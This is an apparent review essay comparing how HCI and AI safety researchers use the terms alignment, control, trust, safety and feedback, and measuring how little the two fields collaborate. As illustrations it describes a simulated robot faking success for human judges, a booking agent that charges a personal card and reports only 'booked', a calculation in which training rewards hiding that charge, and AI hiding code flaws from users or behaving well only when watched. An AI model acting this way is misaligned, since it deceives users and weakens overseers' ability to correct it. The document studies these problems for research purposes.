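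Two groups of HCI researchers have tried to connect their field's vocabulary with that of alignment research. *AI Alignment in the Design of Interactive AI* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) matches alignment concepts to the steps of using a computer. *SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026) extends that scheme to AI agents that act on a user's behalf. The table compares their uses of the five words, and some older uses, with those of safety researchers.

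### Five shared words

| Term | Human-centered use | Safety use | Is the difference only verbal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Terry and colleagues, 2023: users "interactively align" an AI to their goals | Leike and colleagues, 2018: agents act according to the user's intentions | Partly. HCI researchers apply the word to what happens during use, safety researchers to the agent itself. |
| Control | Horvitz, 1999: users can easily start and stop a service | Russell and colleagues, 2016: people can still fix a system they built wrong | No. Safety researchers also ask whether the system would resist. |
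| Trust | Partnership on AI, 2019: people can judge which AI to trust, and for what | Leike and colleagues, 2018: developers have grounds for confidence in an agent | No. A system can win users' trust without being aligned. |
| Safety | Terry and colleagues, 2023: a condition on how the AI does a task | Amodei and colleagues, 2016: no "unintended and harmful behavior" | Mostly, as long as people can check what the system plans to do. |
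| Feedback | Long and Chilton, 2026: what the system tells the user about its results | Christiano and colleagues, 2017: people's choices between clips, which train the AI | Yes, but each kind depends on the other. |

Long and Chilton use "feedback" for both what a machine tells a person and what a person tells a machine, without confusing the two. But a person who gets misleading feedback from a machine will give misleading feedback in return. Shen and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn, from people's approval, to grab a ball. It instead learned to put its hand between the ball and the camera, which looked the same to the people judging it. An HCI researcher might have added a second camera, while a safety researcher might have asked what else the robot would learn from being rewarded for looking successful.

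Terry and colleagues treat safety partly as a matter of checking, and advise that users should be able to review an AI's plan first if its actions are costly, dangerous or impossible to undo. Amodei and his coauthors wanted designers to train systems to avoid dangerous actions. Either approach could keep a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase, but users can't rely on checking when a plan is too long or too fast for anyone to review. Shen and colleagues also use "safety" in a third sense, taken from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who counted it among the values that people rank differently. Someone can reasonably rank safety below freedom in their own life, but a safety researcher would not want a system's designers to treat loss of control as a matter of personal preference.

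The two communities differ more over what "trust" means. HCI researchers mostly study users' attitudes. Shen and colleagues define "trustworthiness" as whether people "decide to trust" a system, though people can also decide to trust someone who is deceiving them. In *Challenges and Choices when Evaluating Alignment in Human-AI Systems*, McVay and de Visser (2025) want researchers to check whether users trust aligned systems more. That assumes the systems are already known to be aligned, and Leike and his coauthors wanted grounds for believing this. Long and Chilton ask for trust that matches what a system can do, which is closer to the safety researchers' concern, but a system that behaves well only when people are watching would still fool its users.

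HCI researchers were already using the word "alignment" when Terry and his coauthors wrote. Earlier that year, Chen, Tielman and colleagues (2023) proposed in *AI Alignment Dialogues* that software for changing people's habits should become aligned by talking with its user, and they studied the idea with a focus group. Long and Chilton define alignment as an "ongoing, interactive process" in which people and AI systems develop and repair a shared understanding. By that definition, a designer can improve alignment without changing the model, for example by making a confirmation screen clearer.

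In *Explaining AI Alignment as an NLPer*, Ruiqi Zhong gives an alignment researcher's definition of alignment as controlling AI systems "to fulfill the intended goal of a designer", excluding work that makes them more capable. Without that exclusion, Zhong argues, most AI research would count as alignment, since most AI researchers are trying to reduce errors. The definition also judges alignment by the designer's goal, which may differ from the user's. If an airline wants to sell upgrades and its customer wants a cheap seat, an assistant that pushes upgrades is aligned with the airline's goal but not the customer's. Terry and colleagues write that the intended outcome is up to the AI's "creator and/or user", which doesn't settle whose goal takes priority when the two conflict. The Partnership on AI's question about aligned goals didn't settle this either.

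### An assistant that is "under control"

In one of Long and Chilton's examples, a user asks an AI agent to book a flight to a conference. The company's payment account has expired, so the agent charges a personal card saved on the booking page. It reports only that the flight is booked. Long and Chilton use the case to show that permission to book a flight doesn't include permission to choose who pays for it.

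Suppose the developers then fix the interface so that the agent shows which card it will use and waits for approval, and the cancel button works. The user now says that the assistant is under control. An HCI researcher would have good reason to agree, because users can easily dismiss and correct the assistant, as the 2019 guidelines recommend.

A safety researcher would ask whether the agent would still accept being stopped if it were more capable. We can't tell from the cancel button's past performance, because an agent that can't get around the button will stop regardless of what its training has rewarded.

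A small calculation shows how capability could matter. Suppose that training gives the version that can pay without asking 1 point for each booking that stands and 0 for each one the user cancels. If the agent mentions the personal card, 20% of users cancel, so it scores 0.8 on average. If it keeps quiet, every user who later finds out cancels. A clumsy agent that half of users catch scores 0.5 by keeping quiet, so training favors telling them. An agent that words its reports so well that only 10% of users find out scores 0.9, so training favors silence. Both agents have the same scoring rule and the same cancel button. Silence scores higher whenever fewer users would find out than would have canceled if told.

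The HCI researcher's question still matters even if an agent would accept any correction, because users can't correct a payment they don't know about. Terry and colleagues refer to both meanings. They cite studies in which doctors and musicians wanted to steer AI tools more directly, and they also cite the "control problem", Nick Bostrom's name for keeping people in charge of a running system that turns out to be flawed. Their scheme develops only the first meaning, in which users steer the tool.

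### Three kinds of alignment for interface designers

Terry and colleagues began with a cycle that applies to any computer, in which the user gives the system input, the system processes it, and the user judges the output. The user of older software chooses an operation, but a user of AI describes an outcome and leaves the AI to choose the operations, so more can go wrong at each step. Terry and colleagues gave each step its own goal and illustrated all three with a request to write a to-do list app.

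| Step | Goal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Specification alignment: the user can say what they want and correct the AI's reading of it | The AI replies that it will write a basic app in JavaScript and HTML that can add and delete items |
| Processing | Process alignment: the user can see and change how the AI does the work | The AI lists the code libraries it will use and lets the user change them |
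| Output | Evaluation support: the user can check and understand the result | The AI runs the app in an isolated test environment and adds comments to the code |

The user and the AI don't have to agree on everything beforehand. A programming assistant can suggest code without asking, because ignoring a bad suggestion takes a second. Whether to ask first depends on how bad a mistake would be, as in the decision models of Horvitz and the Berkeley group.

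The most original part of the paper concerns the middle step. Don Norman had described two gulfs that users must cross, one in working out how to operate a system and one in working out what state it is in. Terry and colleagues added a "Process Gulf", which arises because an AI may produce a result in a way no person would. An image generator, for example, starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a picture. One remedy is a "surrogate process", a simpler process that the user can control to get the same result. In a system by Michael Xieyang Liu and others, the AI writes a program and the software then derives a plain-language outline from it. The user edits the outline, and the AI rewrites the program.

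Terry and his coauthors state that they limit their coverage of AI safety, systems that exploit loopholes in their objectives, and "malicious and/or deceptive AI". That is a fair limit for a paper about interfaces, but deception would affect all three steps. An AI could describe the app the user wants and then write a different one. The surrogate process is especially vulnerable because it shows how someone could have produced the program, not how the AI did. If the AI had hidden a flaw in the code, the outline might omit it, and editing the outline would still make the user feel more in control. Running the app is a better safeguard because it doesn't rely on the AI's account, though it would miss a flaw that appears only on a certain date.

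In a later version, Terry and colleagues renamed the third goal "evaluation alignment" and moved closer to the safety researchers' concerns. They wrote that for sufficiently advanced AI, the gulfs "may be theoretically impossible to fully bridge". They also suggested that interface designers borrow two methods from safety research. One was debate, and the other, from Leike and his coauthors, was to train AI helpers that each assist with part of an evaluation, such as by summarizing what happens to each character in a novel. They expected debate to make an AI's output easier to judge. That was optimistic, because OpenAI's trials had already turned up arguments whose flaws even expert debaters couldn't find. They had, however, consulted people who knew the subject, and they thanked Geoffrey Irving and Iason Gabriel for their comments.

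Other HCI researchers have adopted the three terms. Long and Chilton kept them and added two more, for how an agent adapts to its user over time and how the user's expectations adjust to the agent. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) applies "evaluation alignment" to the screen on which people rated the answers of InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model trained on human feedback. Rating screens are a promising subject for the two fields to work on together, since a confusing one could spoil the data that alignment researchers depend on. However, the terms would become shared vocabulary only if safety researchers adopted them too.

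### A review of 411 papers

The review by Shen and colleagues is the largest attempt to find out what researchers mean by alignment. The team included specialists in HCI, machine learning and natural language processing, with Terry among its advisers. They collected 34,213 records from January 2019 to January 2024, mostly from leading conferences in those three fields. A keyword search of titles and abstracts reduced these to 2,136, and a check against six research questions left 411. Two people coded each paper and agreed 78% of the time, a figure that includes agreement by chance.

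The review distinguished six things that researchers have proposed aligning AI with: instructions, intentions, the preferences people reveal by their choices, the preferences they would ideally have, their interests, and their values. Many papers proposed aligning AI with "humans" without specifying which humans. The review's published counts are by research topic, not by definition, so it is good evidence that meanings vary but doesn't show how often each field used each meaning.

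Machine learning and language researchers mostly collected ratings, rankings and text from people. HCI researchers also used sketches, images and information about the user's situation, but seldom studied rating and ranking. In most studies of people working with AI, researchers assumed that the AI was an assistant less capable than the person, so they would rarely have asked whether a more capable AI would accept being stopped.

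Shen and colleagues say that a paper passed the first screen if its title or abstract contained at least one keyword. But the keywords include "model", which must appear in most machine learning abstracts, and the screen removed 94% of the records, so it was probably stricter than they describe. They also excluded games, physical robots and agents trained by self-play, which rules out the Overcooked experiments and SafeLife. The 2019 starting date excludes the assistance game and the first paper on agent alignment. The remaining papers are therefore better evidence about research on language models than about research on loss of control.

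Shen and colleagues argue that most alignment research is static and runs in one direction, from people to AI, and that researchers should also study "aligning humans to AI". Their source for this criticism is Wikipedia's article on AI alignment. The assistance game is a counterexample, because in it the person changes their behavior to teach the robot. Their case is stronger for slow changes, such as a writer's habits and standards shifting after a year with an AI assistant.

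Shen and colleagues use "aligning humans to AI" to mean that people should learn to understand, question and work with AI. The name is unfortunate, since many safety researchers would take it to describe the outcome they want to prevent. Long and Chilton are more careful. They point out that a user who comes to rely on a memory the agent doesn't have has adapted to the agent but is now less well matched to it.

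The review does discuss deception, under future research. Shen and colleagues write that advanced AI systems may intentionally mislead or disobey people, and suggest comparing what a system does with signals from inside it, somewhat as a polygraph does. They also want training exercises and dashboards for the people who supervise AI. This is close to a joint program in which safety researchers would find the signals and HCI researchers would study whether supervisors notice them.

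### Whether alignment belongs to human-centered computing

In *HCC Is All You Need* (2024), Eric Gilbert of the University of Michigan took the opposite view, that a shared name already existed in human-centered computing (HCC), an academic field that includes HCI. He argued in about a page that alignment means bringing "a complex technology into concert with what people want it to do", and that HCC researchers had worked on this for over 40 years. They had asked which people a technology is for, how to find out what those people want, whether their wants are stable, and whether the result is good for them. He wrote that alignment researchers risked reinventing the answers under new names, and that perhaps nobody needed the word "alignment" at all.

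Gilbert then restated the argument as an equation, "in an effort to observe norms":

{(*AI*, *L*) : *L* ∈ 𝓛, *AI* ∈ arg min ∫ *L*(*AI*′, *h*) d*h*} ⊂ HCC.

Here *h* stands for something people want, and *L* measures how badly a system serves it. An aligned system is one with the lowest total *L* across everything people want. In the equation, finding such systems is part of HCC.

It is a joke, but the argument is strong on one point. Choosing *L* means deciding whose wants count and how to learn them, and HCC researchers have decades of experience with that. The argument is limited because the equation describes the best system without explaining how to get it. Alignment researchers separate specifying the right goal (outer alignment) from ensuring that a trained system adopts it (inner alignment). A team could choose *L* perfectly and train a system that scores well on it, yet the system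 could still pursue something else when conditions change.

Gilbert limited his claim to what he called the "more sensible kind" of alignment, which concerns people's intentions and values, and excluded the kind associated with enthusiasts for artificial general intelligence. The two kinds are hard to separate. His example of research on learning what users want was the 2018 paper by Leike and his coauthors, which also included an agent's possible resistance to being switched off among the problems to solve.

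A reader argued the other side in a comment on Jessica Hullman's blog post about HCI and alignment. The reader imagined a powerful AI system that nobody fully understands. Training has given it a goal that conflicts with human goals, and it is clever enough to manipulate people to achieve that goal. The reader couldn't see how a better user interface would help, and thought the problem was mostly one for machine learning.

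Hullman answered that HCI is about much more than the interface. Its researchers try to bring users' needs into every step of development, which can change what a team decides to build. She described designers making a tool for global health experts to view data on disease outbreaks. The designers had expected to display statistical uncertainty, but found that the experts worried more about differences in data quality from place to place, which the experts knew about but had not written down. She also granted that HCI would not solve many of the specific problems that machine learning researchers call alignment. Her example supports both points. Talking to the experts showed the designers that they had the wrong goal, but the experts had no reason to mislead them, unlike the system the reader had imagined.

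## Citation counts, co-authorship and interviews

Hullman and her reader disagreed about what HCI could contribute to alignment. It is easier to measure how often people from the two fields work together, because researchers can count co-authors and citations. But the largest counts so far compare AI safety with AI ethics, the study of harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions for which nobody is accountable. AI ethics overlaps with HCI but is a different field, so these counts are indirect evidence about HCI and AI safety.

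### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that used at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model remove those that were mainly about something else. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. They classed papers whose keywords all came from one list as pure safety (45%) or pure ethics (46%), and the rest as mixed.

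They then linked people who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. In the resulting network of 4,564 authors, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community, compared with about half if the authors had chosen partners without regard to field.

Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics, but it is unclear how they counted the 51% of authors with a mixed record, whose papers had used both vocabularies. They also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with other ethics researchers. These two percentages imply that for every 100 links within safety there were about 36 between the fields and 77 within ethics, so 177 of 213 links, or 83.1%, were internal. This matches the reported figure with no mixed authors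 in the calculation, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have either dropped them or assigned each one to a side. If they dropped them, the 83.1% describes only people whose papers had never used both vocabularies.

A few people link much of the network, largely because prolific authors are central to any network of this kind. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers and found that 58% ran through the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, and 88% through the best-connected 5%. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, 52.9% of the chains still ran through the top 1%, so only about five percentage points of the 58% have to do with safety and ethics.

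The distances between researchers are also less dramatic. A chain of co-authors connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher within five steps, compared with 21.5% with shuffled labels. It connected only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so by that measure they were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

### Ethics as a stand-in for HCI

None of the 12 conferences is an HCI conference, so the network leaves out researchers who published only at HCI conferences. The keywords split HCI's subjects between the two sides. "Value-sensitive design" and "human-in-the-loop" count as ethics, while "human feedback" and "scalable oversight" count as safety. Someone who studied how people compare clips of a robot would probably count as a safety researcher. The study also starts in 2020, after most of the meetings.

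HCI researchers probably have less contact with safety researchers than ethics researchers do. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences, again none of them in HCI. Two-thirds of the ethics papers appeared at machine learning and language conferences, which also published 97% of the safety papers. Ethics and safety researchers could meet there, while HCI researchers mostly go to other conferences.

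Silva and Oduro also counted studies with people, which are closer to HCI's own expertise. Only 1.1% of the 2,182 safety papers, or about two dozen in six years, involved such studies, compared with 10.5% of the ethics papers. The models were given only titles and abstracts, so they would have missed a small user study mentioned only in the body of a paper. Silva and Oduro also defined safety narrowly, as work on highly capable systems. Even so, most safety researchers in these years had little reason to look for a colleague who could run studies with participants.

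Nobody seems to have published a count of citations between HCI and alignment research. Shen and colleagues collected papers from the relevant fields but sorted them by topic. The nearest substitute is *HCI Papers Cite HCI Papers, Increasingly So* (Chen, 2023), which covers citations to papers published at three leading HCI conferences between 2010 and 2020. Newer papers received a smaller share of their citations from outside HCI. This held even when Chen counted only citations from the first five years after publication, so that older papers did not have more time to be cited.

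The trend could have arisen without other fields losing interest in HCI. HCI conferences may have grown faster than others, and Chen counted the human-robot interaction conference as part of HCI, so a citation from Anca Dragan's field would not count as outside interest. But if other fields were citing HCI less in general, alignment researchers who overlooked it were not unusual. A proper test would compare how often alignment papers and, say, computer vision papers from the same years cited HCI.

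Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score 3,536 safety and ethics papers on how far each engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. They classed 95.4% as "disengagement", which they describe as a deliberate refusal to engage. However, a paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field, and an omission doesn't show that the refusal was deliberate. In 72 of the other 163 papers, researchers acknowledged the other field but kept to their own agenda, in 59 they tried to connect the two, and in 32 they attacked the other side.

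### Interviews and recollections

Published interviews cover the safety side much better than the human-centered side. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, a report for the research nonprofit FAR AI, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. One question was about mistakes the safety community had made. The respondents disagreed more than McLean expected with standard views, such as that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, so safety researchers did not all share one picture of the future. But all 17 people were from the safety side, and McLean's questions were about the future of AI and how to reduce the danger.

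Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the safety community from outside in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They identified four ways it develops and spreads its ideas: career advice and web forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They deliberately did not study parallel communities in depth. Their account still suggests that the two fields were distant partly because safety researchers could recruit newcomers, debate ideas and reward good work without another field's institutions.

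Ahmed presented this research at a workshop at Stanford University on November 16 and 17, 2023, at the end of the period. Valenzuela and Harding's report on the workshop, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), was published the following July. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI co-hosted the event, but the organizers invited safety researchers to meet people who work on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics, so the meeting was again with ethics researchers rather than HCI researchers.

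Some of the work presented there could also have appeared at an HCI conference. Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind had asked focus groups from four marginalized groups in the United States to discuss a language model's answers, and then turned the discussions into rules for the model. The rules differed in important ways from those developers had written, and participants said the process made them feel empowered. The audience questioned whether a company that builds AI should run such a process.

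David Krueger, second author of the 2018 paper on agent alignment, writes in *Diary of a Doomer* (2026) that he joined a leading machine learning group at the University of Montreal in 2013. He expected the experts either to have good reasons not to worry about human extinction, to be looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or not to have thought about it. Mostly, they hadn't. When he told labmates over drinks that superhuman AI would probably "eat the earth", they looked at him as if he were crazy.

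After Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* was published, Yoshua Bengio, then one of Krueger's supervisors, attributed the worry to people reading too much science fiction. An argument on the group's mailing list drew 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio, who now campaigns on these risks. Krueger remembers that almost everyone he talked to about the subject mocked him or called him a fearmonger. These people were machine learning researchers, though, and he was not describing the panels and workshops.

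### Six explanations

People have offered or implied at least six reasons why the contacts led to so little joint work. Each can be tested against the record.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Organizers divided the topics before anyone met | Joint work appears where one group gets both topics |
| The communities had different systems in mind | HCI researchers rarely discuss AI with goals of its own, and the gap narrows once both study the same systems |
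| Researchers earned credit in different places | People who publish at the same conferences work together |
| The communities distrusted each other | Papers and recollections contain attacks and refusals |
| Nobody paid for follow-up | Well-funded contacts lead to joint work |
| They had no shared experiment | Joint papers cluster around a common task or tool |

The division of topics has the most support. The 2009 panel, the White House workshops, the Partnership on AI and the IEEE committees all separated human-AI collaboration from loss of control. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the same pattern between safety and ethics, where people share a venue and agree that "you handle fairness, we handle alignment" without asking how the two interact.

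A workshop in September 2025 deliberately mixed researchers from different fields. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) report in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* that its 70 participants were split about evenly between machine learning and the social sciences. Each topic had two leaders with different expertise, and six mixed groups rotated through the topics. Machine learning researchers and psychologists then wrote a research agenda together. But the participants had applied to come, so they were already interested in other fields, and the workshop was more about teamwork with AI than loss of control. Mixing people is also not enough to produce joint work. The Hastings Center workshops, which Wendell Wallach had designed to bring in missing fields, mixed them too, but no AI researcher wrote an essay with an ethicist.

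Some HCI researchers plainly do discuss AI pursuing its own goals or conflicting with human goals, which weakens the idea that the communities had different systems in mind. *Regulating AI* (2026), a comparison of US state policy with research, found the subject mentioned in 48% of a sample of papers from HCI and related fields, and in none of the state committee reports. The sample came from a repository of work on AI risks, so it overstates how often HCI researchers discuss the subject.

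Safety researchers often studied ordinary systems. For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research in November 2023 and followed up references from 11 influential papers, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the first paper on assistance games. They found 2,783 candidate papers and kept 383. The most common risk in these papers was noisy or unusual data, and the least common was undesirable behavior, which includes agents that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards. Their search terms included "robust", which favors conventional engineering, and they left out the web forums where much of the discussion of advanced AI takes place. The review therefore shows how broad safety research was, but not what people at Bostrom's institute or MIRI were thinking about.

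If the gap existed because the two communities studied different systems, it should have narrowed quickly after about 2022, when both began studying the same language models. But *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (2025), a proposal for a workshop at the main HCI conference, describes HCI as "notably absent" from three alignment workshops at machine learning conferences in 2024. By then, the proposed workshop's organizers had begun holding their own events at both HCI and machine learning conferences.

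Separate rewards explain part of this. At Stanford, Ahmed said that the Alignment Forum, a website where moderators decide who is expert enough to post, works somewhat like a journal for safety research. Posting there does little to help an HCI researcher get tenure, and a paper at an HCI conference may be just as little help to a safety researcher at a company. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, argues that safety researchers avoided academia's problems by publishing this way but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Sharing a conference doesn't guarantee collaboration, though, since safety and ethics researchers publish at the same machine learning conferences and most still co-author papers within their own group.

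There is good evidence of distrust, but hardly any of it involves HCI. Krueger's opponents were machine learning researchers, and the few papers that attack the other side come from the dispute between safety and ethics, more often from the ethics side. People may be ruder in conversation than in print, so there may have been more bad feeling than the 32 hostile papers suggest. Still, when HCI and safety researchers dealt with each other, they were friendly. Terry and his coauthors, for example, thanked Geoffrey Irving for his comments. Krueger first found that his colleagues hadn't thought about the subject, and that fits the relationship with HCI better than his later memories of mockery do.

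Funding does not explain much about whether the two fields worked together. Berkeley's center was well funded and produced joint work, as expected if funding mattered, but Dragan already belonged to both fields. The Partnership on AI also had money but kept its groups apart. OpenAI paid for its debate trials and came to doubt that more experiments with people would help. Valenzuela and Harding mention no joint project that failed for lack of funds.

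Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, which co-hosted the Stanford workshop, reported that Seth Lazar and other participants were already planning more events. Fourteen people later signed the *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (2025), including Krueger, Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind and Nathan Lambert, who had spoken at Stanford. It is unclear whether the workshop led to the agenda.

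The lack of a shared experiment is a better explanation. The closest contacts in this history formed around something both sides could use, such as the cooking game Overcooked, a way of training agents from people's approval, or an interactive diagram. But a shared task may spread methods without bringing people together. Some machine learning researchers who used Overcooked borrowed questionnaires from human factors research, apparently without working with anyone from that field.

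A shared experiment also needs an agreed measure of success. The barrier that participants in the 2025 workshop named most often was too little theory of human-AI interaction. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues offer one candidate, which they call complementarity. If *r* measures how well a task goes, a person and an AI complement each other only when

*r*(person and AI) > max(*r*(person alone), *r*(AI alone)).

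If a doctor is right 80% of the time, an AI 85% and the two together 83%, the AI has helped the doctor, but the pair is less accurate than the AI alone. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues want to make this comparison over the whole time a person and an AI work together, because an answer that users like today can make them rely on the AI too much next month. Safety researchers could use the same comparison to check whether a human supervisor improves on an unsupervised system, as human oversight assumes.

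### Whether specialization cost anything

The two fields may have been right to work separately. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favor more contact between safety and ethics, but they grant that separate communities can follow independent lines of inquiry that a forced synthesis would weaken. Joint work also takes time, and researchers who avoid an argument about values can get on with a technical problem. Christiano's team had no HCI co-author when it taught a simulated robot to do backflips, and better interfaces would not have solved the hardest problem in OpenAI's debate trials.

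Something was lost, though, because OpenAI's team had to rediscover that online workers rush, which HCI researchers already knew. HCI researchers see a wider loss, although they have an obvious interest in saying so. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* argues that alignment research treats the user interface as an "implementation detail", and Long and Chilton write that it often reduces people to sources of labels, rankings and demonstrations.

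Lambert, who works on training language models, had no such interest. At Stanford he pointed out that learning from human feedback assumes people's preferences are stable over time and don't depend on context. He said many such assumptions go unchallenged, partly because companies keep most of their reward models private. HCI research could not fix that, but HCI researchers had studied for years how people's judgments change with the situation.

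At the same workshop, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, lead author of the first paper on assistance games, presented a result he had proved with Simon Zhuang. If a system optimizes only some of the things a person cares about, then under fairly mild assumptions it will eventually leave the person worse off, with no limit on how much worse. The system keeps improving the things it measures by using up the others. An assistant scored on finished tasks, for example, could finish more by interrupting its user more often. Some in the audience doubted that the proof applies to real systems, because it treats the things people care about as independent. If finishing tasks well usually saves the user's attention too, the harm may never occur.

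Hadfield-Menell used the argument to call for including more people in AI development, but it also applies to research teams. A team without anyone who studies users' attention is less likely to measure it. Researchers could test how much this matters by training the same model twice, once on judgments from an ordinary rating screen and once on judgments from a screen that HCI researchers had designed and tested. They could then compare how often each model gives persuasive but wrong answers.
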